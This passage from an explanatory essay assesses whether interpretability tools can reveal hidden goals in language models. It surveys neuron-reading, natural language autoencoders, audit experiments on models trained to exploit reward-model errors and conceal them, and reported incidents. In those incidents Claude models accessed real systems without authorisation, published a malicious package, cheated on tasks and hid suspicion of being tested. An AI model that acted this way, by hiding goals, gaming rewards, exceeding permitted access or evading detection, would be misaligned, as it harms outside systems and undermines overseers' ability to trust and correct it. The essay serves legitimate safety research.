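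The model has groups of neurons, called experts, and uses only some of these groups for each token. The researchers first switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the expert neurons, which raised the model's loss by 2.9 per cent. They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron they tested. A second model, given only a neuron's description, could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. When the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from its description, they repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The agents could also write text that activated a neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

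This is much better evidence than a judgement that a neuron looks tidy, especially the last result, which is a successful prediction about new inputs. But random text is an easy comparison. The description "Colorado" will beat random text even if the neuron fires for any western state, and only passages about other western states, such as Utah or Nevada, would expose the mistake.

The 2.9 per cent is also an average, which can hide rare failures. If a model's loss is normally 2, and switching off the weak activations raises it by 10 on one token in 10,000, the average would rise by only 0.001, or 0.05 per cent, even though the model's behaviour on those tokens had changed completely. A dangerous goal might matter on tokens that rare. Tigges and colleagues also found that descriptions work best when neurons fire strongly, and that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

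inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the first experiment on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed on each token fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent as the models grew. But the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Larger models may have parts that are easier to recognise, as Cammarata claims, while giving researchers more parts to put together.

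Other researchers have found support for reading neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as SAE features do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is about the Gospel of John, so its output is consistent even though the inputs look unrelated.

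*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2026) supports the older view, finding that even the neurons most strongly tied to a concept consistently respond to other concepts too, although each concept tends to produce activations within its own range. This may conflict less with Cammarata's results than it seems, because a neuron can represent one concept when it fires strongly and several when it fires weakly. Superposition may also exist in one part of a network and not in another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects concepts to share space in the residual stream, where the need to save room is greatest, but not in the neurons, where interference would be too harmful.

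Neurons do reasonably well on the second test when used to read concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to steer models about as well as trained methods could. Neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Knowing what a neuron does is useful, but these tests didn't examine the network's goals.

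### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the SAE's list of features with ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic in May. (Kantamneni also led the 2025 tests on 113 datasets.) It works as follows:

1. Researchers run text through the model they want to study and record an activation list $h$ from the residual stream.
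2. A copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives $h$ in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description $z$.
3. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a list $\hat h$.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small error $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the same error.

The idea is like testing a witness by having a police artist who never saw the suspect draw the face from the witness's description. If the drawing matches a photograph of the suspect, the description must have contained information about the face.

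Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained. Always guessing the average activation gives 0 and perfect reconstruction gives 1. Their finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8, so they left 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained.

The reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. In early experiments, some NLAs produced garbled text while their reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each passage. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The descriptions may sound like plausible accounts of a model's thinking partly because another model wrote the first training examples.

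The verbalizer's wording might also contain a code that only the reconstructor can decode. To check this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

They also tested whether the descriptions contained information that the activations should hold. Scores generally improved during training on three Claude models, although on one classification task the score rose only from 83 to 86 per cent. A language model that read the original text could probably do well on all these tasks, so the scores are evidence that NLAs learn something, but not that researchers need an NLA to find it out.

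### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text did not mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several tokens were also more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.

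Researchers can catch an invented chronicle by checking the description against the text. They have no such record of what the model was considering, so they can't check claims about its intentions this way, and those are the claims that matter for the opacity argument. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer could draw its own conclusions and describe something that was never in the activation. A probe is too simple to do this.

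The researchers therefore use NLAs to suggest explanations and other methods to check them. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA descriptions referred to the user as a Russian speaker well before the answer began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. Nobody would have known to build a probe to test whether the model thought the user was secretly Russian. The descriptions led the researchers to suspect bad training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated a question into English but left the answer in another language.

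In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before the tool replied. A separate method estimates how SAE features affect one another and the final answer, and it also found a feature for "ends with 91" that was active from the start and had more influence than the tool's result. The NLA descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

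### Editing a description to change an action

Descriptions also have to pass the second test. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to refer to a mouse. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. "Rabbit" disappeared once the change was strong enough, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the method worked only about half the time, and some of the lines made little sense.

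An experiment about rewards came closer to reading a goal. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a line of code in its instructions implied that even numbers would be rewarded. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the text description and altered the activations to match, the model gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it had not simply pushed the model towards saying a particular word.

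This is the most relevant evidence that an NLA can read something behind an action. But the edit changed what the model believed would earn a reward and left its tendency to seek the reward, which is closer to a goal, the same. The effect was also fragile. Small changes to the prompt affected the model's choice, and the researchers could not reproduce the result through Anthropic's public service.

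NLAs have been most useful so far for detecting whether a model suspects it is being tested. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if any of the descriptions contained the claim that the model was being evaluated. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. They flagged more than 5 per cent of responses on 10 of 16 real evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The share of flagged responses moved in the predicted direction when they altered the model's activations to make it more or less suspicious, and it fell or stayed the same when they made the tests more realistic.

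In one evaluation, however, which tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the model wrote down its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. Sampling explains part of this. If a model states its suspicion in 1 per cent of a long response, a sample of 50 random tokens will miss that passage about 60 per cent of the time. But the descriptions did not mention the suspicion even at tokens right next to where the model stated it. An NLA's failure to detect a suspicion is therefore weak evidence that the model had none.

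An NLA writes about 500 tokens to describe one activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A model may also hold information that it cannot put into words, such as the trigger for a planted behaviour, and the researchers do not know whether an NLA would find it.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers a researcher's questions about an activation, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" Researchers train it on activations paired with questions whose answers they already know. This makes it more direct than an NLA, but the researcher must again think of the right question.

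An oracle's answer can also draw on hints in the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles and found that rewording a question raised or lowered their scores by as much as 10 per cent. When asked why a model had responded as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently produced an unrelated, made-up story about memorable brand names. The researchers had trained these oracles on one narrow dataset, so better training might help. An NLA's unprompted mention of Russian is still stronger evidence than an oracle's "yes" answer to a question about Russian.

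### From named parts to a goal

Suppose Cammarata's estimate is right and researchers can name nearly every neuron's job. In an agent like the one from CoinRun, they might find neurons for coins, walls, enemies and jumping. An agent that wants coins would need all of these, but so might an agent that wants to go right and has learned that coins are irrelevant. The two agents could have the same kinds of neurons and differ in which ones decide the next move, so a list of each neuron's job might not be enough to tell their goals apart.

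Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw a version of this in a model that researchers in an earlier study had trained to exploit known errors in the system that scores its answers. With SAE features, they could identify separate habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the aim behind them. NLA descriptions sometimes mentioned the aim. However, the model had been trained on documents describing those scoring errors, and there might be no such documents for a goal that arose by itself.

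Nanda makes a related objection to reading neurons one at a time. In his deliberately silly example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. The number of combinations is a real difficulty, since GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, not counting larger groups.

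Researchers do not have to examine every pair, because most neurons have little effect on any particular output. In the 491 example, they traced a few parts that had competing effects on one answer. Cammarata also expects the work to get easier as it proceeds, because each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing. If he is right, a network's size is less of an obstacle than it seems.

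But explaining one answer is easier than finding a goal. For each token, Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's active experts. A model with 40 such layers would still have 12,800 active neurons to explain for every token. To find a goal, researchers would have to discover what thousands of these explanations have in common, then use that to predict the model's choices in a situation where other goals would lead to different choices. In 2024 a researcher writing in Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability work, listed getting from understandable parts to an understanding of the whole model as a separate challenge. None of the experiments on SAEs, neurons or NLAs has yet completed both steps for a goal that nobody had planted or suggested.

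An inactive goal is even harder to detect with an NLA, which reads only activations. By contrast, researchers can examine what a neuron adds to the residual stream even when the neuron is inactive, because that contribution is fixed in the weights. Shone and Dunlap found neurons behind planted behaviours by comparing each neuron in an altered model with the same neuron in the original. But for a goal that formed during the original training, there may be no earlier copy that has the same abilities but lacks the goal.

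## Checking whether audits find hidden goals

Nobody has an answer key for a real model's goals, but researchers can make one by training a model to have a goal they choose. In an audit experiment, one group plants a goal or behaviour that no developer would want, then trains the model not to admit it. A second group, which doesn't know what the flaw is, investigates the model with the tools the rules allow. The first group scores the second group's report.

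The score directly measures accuracy, the first of the three tests for a reading. It also shows whether someone with a tool reaches the right answer, which tests of the tool alone can't show. The relevant comparison for the present version of the opacity argument is between auditors who can look inside a model and auditors who can only talk to it.

### A model that wanted high marks

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) reports an experiment of this kind at Anthropic. The researchers wanted to plant in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the goal of doing whatever it believed reward models score highly, even when it knew that users would not want it. A reward model is a second AI that scores a chatbot's answers during training in place of human raters. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot that knew about the mistakes could exploit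 them.

The researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving extra marks to any recipe containing chocolate and taking marks off answers that tell people to see a doctor. They trained the model on fake paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs that described these mistakes as real findings, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them.

A model that keeps adding chocolate to recipes might have learned 47 separate habits rather than a goal. Marks and colleagues tested for a goal in much the same way as moving the coin in CoinRun. They found that the model had also become much more likely to exploit five reward-model mistakes that its training had never rewarded. They then showed it news articles, including one that described a new mistake, such as giving higher scores to answers with blocks of computer code. The model sometimes added a needless block of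 code to an answer about solar panels, and it was more likely to adopt such a preference when the article attributed it to reward models than to another group, such as mathematicians. This is good evidence of a goal, because the behaviour carried over to situations outside the training.

At this stage the model sometimes admitted what it was doing. To discourage this, the researchers included among the 52 invented mistakes one in which reward models give extremely low scores to answers that acknowledge such mistakes. They also trained the model not to admit what it was doing when asked questions designed to expose it.

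### Four teams look for the goal

Four teams then investigated the model:

| Team | Access | How it found the invented documents | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, SAEs | An SAE feature for reward model mistakes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, SAEs | Conversation and SAE features | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no SAEs | Conversation and keyword search | 10 |
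| 4 | Conversation only | Did not find them | More than 70 |

To succeed, a team had to explain one odd habit, ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, as an attempt to exploit mistakes in the reward model. It also had to list more than 90 per cent of the 52 mistakes. The training data for teams 1 to 3 included 4.5 million pieces of text. About one in 10,000 was an invented document, and finding one of these made the rest of the task easy.

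Team 1 found them after one researcher had worked for 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI "that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the SAE features that the sentence activated. After almost 200 features, the researcher found one that responded to text about reward model mistakes. The invented documents were among the passages that activated it most. Team 2 found a similar feature more slowly, after cataloguing the model's strange behaviours.

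Team 3 used prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's answer and lets the model continue. The team opened a fake private scratchpad with a line about what the model should remember not to mention, and collected hundreds of continuations. Some of them mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for those terms, but a search for "Carlos Mendoza" succeeded first. This was a made-up name that the AI generating the data happened to use repeatedly. Auditors would be unlikely to have that shortcut in a real audit, but Marks and colleagues think the planned searches would have worked immediately.

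Team 4, researchers from outside Anthropic, came close at times, for instance when the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10, but they identified fewer than 15 per cent of the behaviours. They could not rule out that each odd behaviour had been trained in separately. The training data would have helped them do so, because it contained no demonstrations of some of the behaviours.

Comparing teams 3 and 4 suggests that team 3 succeeded because it had the training data. Team 3 was also allowed to use the model's weights, but it interacted with the model only by talking to it, as team 4 did. Team 4 could in principle have succeeded too, because the model would describe the Oxford study and all 52 mistakes to anyone who asked about the study by name. But there were only four teams, and they differed in size and background. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the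 comparison in its summary for general readers, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025).

### What the sparse autoencoders added

The SAE feature behind team 1's quick success may have done no more than match one text about badly behaved AI with another. The researchers first thought the SAE had extracted something that the model knew and was hiding. They then tried semantic search, a much simpler method that ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. When they used team 1's sentence as the query, one of the invented documents ranked 20th out of millions. The search used a small separate model and did not involve the model under investigation, so it cannot have revealed anything that model was hiding.

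SAEs did better when the auditor started from an example of the behaviour. Searching the training data for text resembling an omelette recipe with chocolate in it returns recipes. But when Marks and colleagues examined the features active while the model wrote such a recipe, they found some for reward model mistakes as well as some for cooking. Features for these mistakes were also active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where they made up two of the 83 features active for more than 90 per cent of ordinary questions. Searching the training data could not have shown that the model was representing these mistakes whenever it was about to answer.

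The researchers also changed the strength of these features and measured the effect on the odd behaviours. The effect was often large, but sometimes in the opposite direction from what they expected, and they did not know why. The features therefore only partly pass the second test for a reading. The researchers also knew by then what they were looking for, and they acknowledge that a blind auditor might not have tried the same inputs.

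Conversation could reveal the secret as well. When the model wrote both sides of a conversation, the "user" mentioned reward model mistakes in 1.2 per cent of conversations and the assistant in 0.2 per cent. The higher rate is enough to be useful, since an auditor who generated 100 such conversations would have about a 70 per cent chance of seeing at least one mention. But the model also mentioned these mistakes in 2.4 per cent of the texts it wrote from an empty prompt, probably because it had recently been trained on so many documents about them. This method would not reveal a goal that nobody had written documents about.

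### Fifty-six models and an automatic auditor

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of having only a few human teams by using an AI agent as the auditor. Researchers can have an agent repeat an audit as often as they like, and it doesn't remember the answer from earlier runs.

Researchers planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy, and giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model either on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then made two versions of each resulting model, both trained not to confess. One version was trained only on examples of answers that gave nothing away, while the other was also penalised for confessing. This produced 14 × 2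 × 2 = 56 models.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 settings it also had one extra tool. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits for each combination of model and setting. The success rates they report for black-box tools, along with one white-box tool, are:

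| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a second AI writing many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with the same help | 51.6% |
| No extra tool | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without help | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, a program that runs staged conversations | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest (white-box) | 22.3% |

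In text completion, the model continues a piece of ordinary text instead of answering as a chatbot. This method worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, with a success rate above 80 per cent. This makes sense, since those models had been trained to continue documents about themselves.

White-box tools helped auditors with only one of the four types of model. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned from documents and been trained against confessing by example only. They made little difference on models that had learned from conversations and been trained against confessing in the same way. On models that had also been penalised for confessing, auditors with white-box tools did between 3 and 4 percentage points worse than auditors who only chatted with the model. Activation oracles were among the better white-box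 tools, but SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

Some clear successes don't show in the average. One planted behaviour was scepticism about laws to regulate AI. On one type of model, the agent detected it in 1 of 16 audits by chatting, in 8 with SAEs and in 14 with activation oracles, but in 15 with two of the black-box tools with help. No white-box tool helped to expose the model that praised only Anthropic's staff. Black-box auditors exposed that model by making it write the user's messages, because it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

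These results count against the idea that auditors need interpretability to find a hidden behaviour. They are weaker evidence about hidden goals, because several of the 14 behaviours are habits. For example, a model that becomes more and more enthusiastic during a conversation isn't pursuing a goal. Auditors can see enthusiasm directly in a chat log, but they may not be able to see an aim that lies behind many different actions, and white-box tools might help more there.

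### Why good evidence didn't help the agent

Some tools produced useful evidence, but the agent failed to turn it into a correct answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

In two thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. When the agent could write the start of the model's answer, it often chose words that the model would probably have used anyway, which defeats the purpose. The second AI helped because it did this work for the agent.

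Tools could also distract the agent from a better approach. After reading Petri's summaries, it asked the model about a third as many questions as it otherwise would, and in half of those audits it used the questions to follow up ideas from the summaries. It caught some behaviours more often but missed others that it would usually have found by chatting with the model. The "honesty" tool was worse, since it often made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent then investigated the false confessions.

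The agent could have the right evidence and still not see what it meant. When one model couldn't solve a programming problem, it cheated by writing code that just returned the tests' expected answers. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for this kind of cheating. The connection is easy to see once you know the answer, but an auditor has to think of it among thousands of other possibilities.

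A more capable agent might do better on all three counts, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. The benchmark therefore measures what a fairly small model could do with these tools, and an expert might learn more from them.

### Finding the goal without the training data

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn activations into text, have done better than SAEs at one difficult version of the task. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the model whose hidden goal was to get high marks, this time with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. They trained an NLA and an SAE on general text without any of the invented documents. This made the task harder, because in an earlier study agents succeeded with an SAE trained on those documents but failed with one trained without them.

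In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors who had a natural language autoencoder (NLA) but no access to the training data identified the model's hidden goal in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts. Without an NLA, they succeeded in less than 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the NLA's description of the model's activations called this a case of "known reward model biases". NLAs also raised the success rate when auditors had all the training data, while sparse autoencoders (SAEs) didn't reliably help in any setting.

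This is the best evidence so far that a white-box tool can help an auditor find a planted goal that conversation alone rarely uncovers. The NLA helped the agent see what the odd behaviours had in common, and so infer a goal from them, though it did not reveal more of the behaviours. But the auditors still failed at least 85 per cent of the time. The NLA also started as a copy of the audited model, so it already had what that model had learned from the invented documents, and the output of an NLA that read a later layer never mentioned reward models. Some of the improvement may also reflect the marking scheme. The researchers thought an earlier version gave too little credit to evidence from a model's internals, so they added a rule to credit it and checked the new scheme against their own judgement of 22 reports.

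The agents also did better with only the pretraining text than with all the data. When they had the later chat examples too, they assumed the problem was in those examples and mostly searched them. With only the pretraining text, they often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once.

### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose you think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a hidden goal, and an audit finds nothing. If $p$ is your initial probability and $s$ is the audit's sensitivity, meaning the proportion of hidden goals it catches, then the new probability, assuming no false alarms, is

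$$
P(\text{goal}\mid\text{clean}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)} .
$$

If 200 of 1,000 models had a hidden goal, an audit as sensitive as AuditBench's chat-only agent would catch 71 of them (35.5 per cent) and miss 129. It would also pass the 800 models without one, so 129 of the 929 models that passed, or about 14 per cent, would have a hidden goal. With the best black-box tool, the audit would miss 84, so 84 of the 884 models that passed, or about 10 per cent, would have one.

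| Sensitivity taken from | Goals caught | Chance of a hidden goal after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| NLA without training data, at best | 15% | 17.5% |
| AuditBench, chat only | 35.5% | 13.9% |
| AuditBench, best tool | 58.0% | 9.5% |
| AuditBench, best tool on its easiest type of model | 86.6% | 3.2% |

A clean audit is therefore evidence against a hidden goal, but not very strong evidence. For a clean result to lower the probability of a hidden goal from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, the audit would have to catch about 96 per cent of hidden goals.

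The AuditBench figures probably overstate how well a real audit would do, because the agent had ten guesses and needed only one to be right. Every model tested had something planted in it, so the figures don't show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model with no hidden goal. The agent also had to make ten guesses every time, so it could never report that it had found nothing. Suppose auditors using the best tool wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the models without hidden goals. They would then pass only 640 of those 800 models, and the chance of a hidden goal after a clean audit would be 84 out of 724, or about 12 per cent. Only 116 of the 276 flagged models, or 42 per cent, would have a hidden goal.

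Audits of the same kind tend to miss the same things, so repeating one helps less than it would if their misses were unrelated. If they were unrelated, and a second audit with the best tool had the same sensitivity as the first, two clean results would bring the probability down to about 4 per cent. By chatting, the AuditBench agent detected a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but on one type of model it found the planted scepticism about regulation in only 1 of 16. Even a hundred clean audits would be weak evidence against a goal that the method can't detect. Running audits with different weaknesses would be more useful, for example one based on conversation and another on activations.

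### Whether planted goals are easier to find

All these figures come from flaws that researchers planted, and goals a model learns by accident would probably be harder to find. Researchers planted each flaw by training the model on documents or conversations about it, and three of the four human teams succeeded by finding such documents. An accidental goal might come from slight pressures spread over millions of examples, none of which mentions it. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite evidence that training a model on one narrow subject changes a small, readable part of its activations. The auditors in these experiments also knew that there was something to find.

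In other ways, planted flaws may be harder to find than accidental ones. Researchers trained these models to keep a secret, whereas a model that learned a goal by accident, as the CoinRun agent did, might not tend to hide it. A strong accidental goal might also affect many kinds of behaviour and so give auditors more clues than a quirk that appears only when someone mentions Anthropic.

The accidental goal that matters most to the opacity argument is one that a capable system hides for its own reasons. Prefilling worked on Marks and colleagues' model even though they had trained it to resist such tricks, but they doubt that it would keep working on systems that are better at keeping secrets. Their doubt is consistent with the results from AuditBench, where average success across the tools fell from 51.3 per cent on the easiest type of model to 22.2 per cent on the hardest, although the planted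 behaviours were the same. At that sensitivity, a clean audit would reduce a 20 per cent probability of a hidden goal only to about 16 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which type most resembles future systems, so we can't assume that any of these numbers apply to a real model.

### Audits before release

Anthropic used NLAs in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them in 2026. One test checked whether Claude would do something destructive while writing code, such as deleting important files. The NLA descriptions suggested that Claude suspected it was being tested 16 per cent of the time, although it never said so. The figure was 26 per cent on a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 per cent in ordinary use. Good behaviour in an audit is less reassuring when the model suspects it is being tested.

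Anthropic also reports that Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and the NLA descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about how to avoid detection. Nobody had planted that intention, so this case is closer than the experiments to what an auditor hopes to find. But the descriptions cover the model's state during only one task, so they don't show that it has a lasting goal of deceiving its developers.

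An accident put these audits to a harder test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, disclosed on 30 July 2026, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and a fourth that the company found later. The models were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave it to them. In its later alignment assessment, Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe.

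The audits had found milder versions of the same behaviour. Claude Fable 5 had talked itself into fixing prices in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical, and Mythos Preview had searched for users' login details during a task. But Anthropic had never tested models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted limits. After the incidents, it simulated one. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of attempts, and two newer models did so in roughly 30 per cent.

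So the behaviour was common once the auditors created the right situation, and they could see it without white-box tools. An audit can fail because its tools are weak or because nobody thinks of the situation that would reveal the problem. Reading the model's internals might have revealed it anyway, but Anthropic had NLAs by then and its audits still gave no warning.

### What the models were trying to do

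In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. It wrote repeatedly in its reasoning that the internet it had reached was a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely took these statements at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It now says that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model said.

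Three explanations fit the written reasoning. Mythos 5 may have honestly believed that nothing was real, it may have known the truth and not cared, or its wish to finish the task may have distorted how it read the evidence. Anthropic tried to tell which was right by changing parts of the record and replaying them.

When shown each piece of evidence on its own, other copies of Mythos 5 judged 79 per cent of it to be a sign of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1 per cent. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, which counts against a simple honest mistake.

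The researchers then made it clearer that the internet was real, just before the model decided to publish the package. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still went ahead in roughly 45 per cent, about as often as before. When they added a line stating outright that it was dealing with a live system on the public internet, it never published the package by the original route, although in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. This change suggests that the model cared at least to some degree.

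Reminders about the limits of the task soon lost their effect. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when a reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 per cent of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity made it more likely to continue.

The other two models that Anthropic studied in depth behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and reached the wrong conclusion. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name, but in replays from that point it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time, so the good outcome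 may have been luck. When its instructions allowed it to abandon a broken task without penalty, it always did so soon after its original target disappeared. This suggests it was attached to completing the task only while it saw no acceptable way out.

Anthropic concludes that the incidents involved biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no evidence that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks, tried to evade oversight or worked with other agents.

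Interpretability played a small part in these conclusions. While Mythos 5 was calling its environment simulated, the NLA described it as real at 44 of 234 points, or 19 per cent. A second tool, which compares activations with those that usually come before a given word, detected words of doubt such as "perhaps" slightly more often than in comparable text (11.6 against 8.2 per cent). Anthropic regards this as weak evidence that the model's statements didn't fully match its internal state. The NLA also described the model as rationalising in about 4 per cent of its answers to later questions. But the model was writing an argument for carrying on at the time, so the description "building a justification for continuing" might only reflect the text. Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience with them, even though it had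 just found that Mythos 5's statements were unreliable.

The replays are the most convincing evidence here, because each explanation led to a different prediction and the researchers could see which prediction failed. They rely on changing the model's situation rather than reading its activations. But Anthropic did the work itself and often used its own models to classify the results. It has signed an agreement with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, for an independent investigation of all four incidents. METR will have wide access to transcripts and employees, who may share confidential information with it.

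### What Anthropic told Congress

Anthropic also had to explain the models' motives to politicians. Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, quotes its written answer of 24 August. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 had "correctly identified" that publishing the package would be a real attack if its environment were real, and had then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". Casar found this troubling in itself, because the model had reasoned itself out of a correct conclusion. He also complained that Anthropic had described follow-up experiments but said very little about their results.

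Anthropic reportedly also told Casar that misaligned goals had not caused the incidents. Ethan Perez, a researcher at the company, reportedly said later that the statement was a mistake and didn't reflect Anthropic's best understanding.

Whether the statement was false depends partly on what counts as a goal. Anthropic found no sign that the models had secretly adopted an aim of their own, so if that is what "misaligned goals" means, its evidence, though limited, supports the statement. But the developers wanted the models to finish the task unless doing so might harm strangers, and in these incidents the models often acted on a different goal, closer to finishing the task regardless. That goal was hardly hidden, since the task was in the prompt. Anthropic's audits had not shown how much harm the models would risk to achieve it.

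## Testing whether generalists misjudge how opaque models are

Casar had to rely on a letter from the company that made the Claude models to work out why they had attacked real computers. Most people who judge the opacity argument are in a similar position, because they read a newspaper article, a blog post or a chatbot's summary, and rarely the paper behind it. If those accounts mislead readers in one direction, people could reason carefully and still be wrong about what researchers can read inside a model.

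### What a fair test would need

To show that generalists systematically misjudge how opaque models are, researchers would need a question with a known answer, a record of generalists' answers to it, and errors that tend to go in the same direction.

The experiments on probes and audits supply plenty of questions. For example, how often did an auditor with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), but without the training data, identify the planted goal in Anthropic's test? The answer is 15 per cent at best. If $a$ is the right answer and $x_i$ is the answer that person $i$ gives, the average error is

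$$
\text{bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - a).
$$

Suppose the correct figure is 15 per cent and five people estimate it at 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 per cent. Four of them are wrong, but their errors cancel out, so the bias is zero. If they instead say 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 per cent, they all overrate the tool, and the bias is 35 percentage points.

The choice of questions alone could bias the results. If every question asked whether researchers can do something and the right answer was always no, people who tend to say yes would seem to overrate transparency. The questions would also have to separate concepts from goals, since someone may correctly believe that a tool can find the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge in a network and wrongly infer that it can find a plan. Interpretability researchers should answer the same questions, to show whether outsiders do worse. To test whether summaries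 cause any misjudgment, researchers could randomly give half the participants a summary and the other half the paper.

Published statements are much easier to collect, but people write to persuade and entertain as well as to report what they believe. Striking mistakes also spread more than accurate summaries. A collection of mistakes shows that people make them, but not how often.

### A question about 2028

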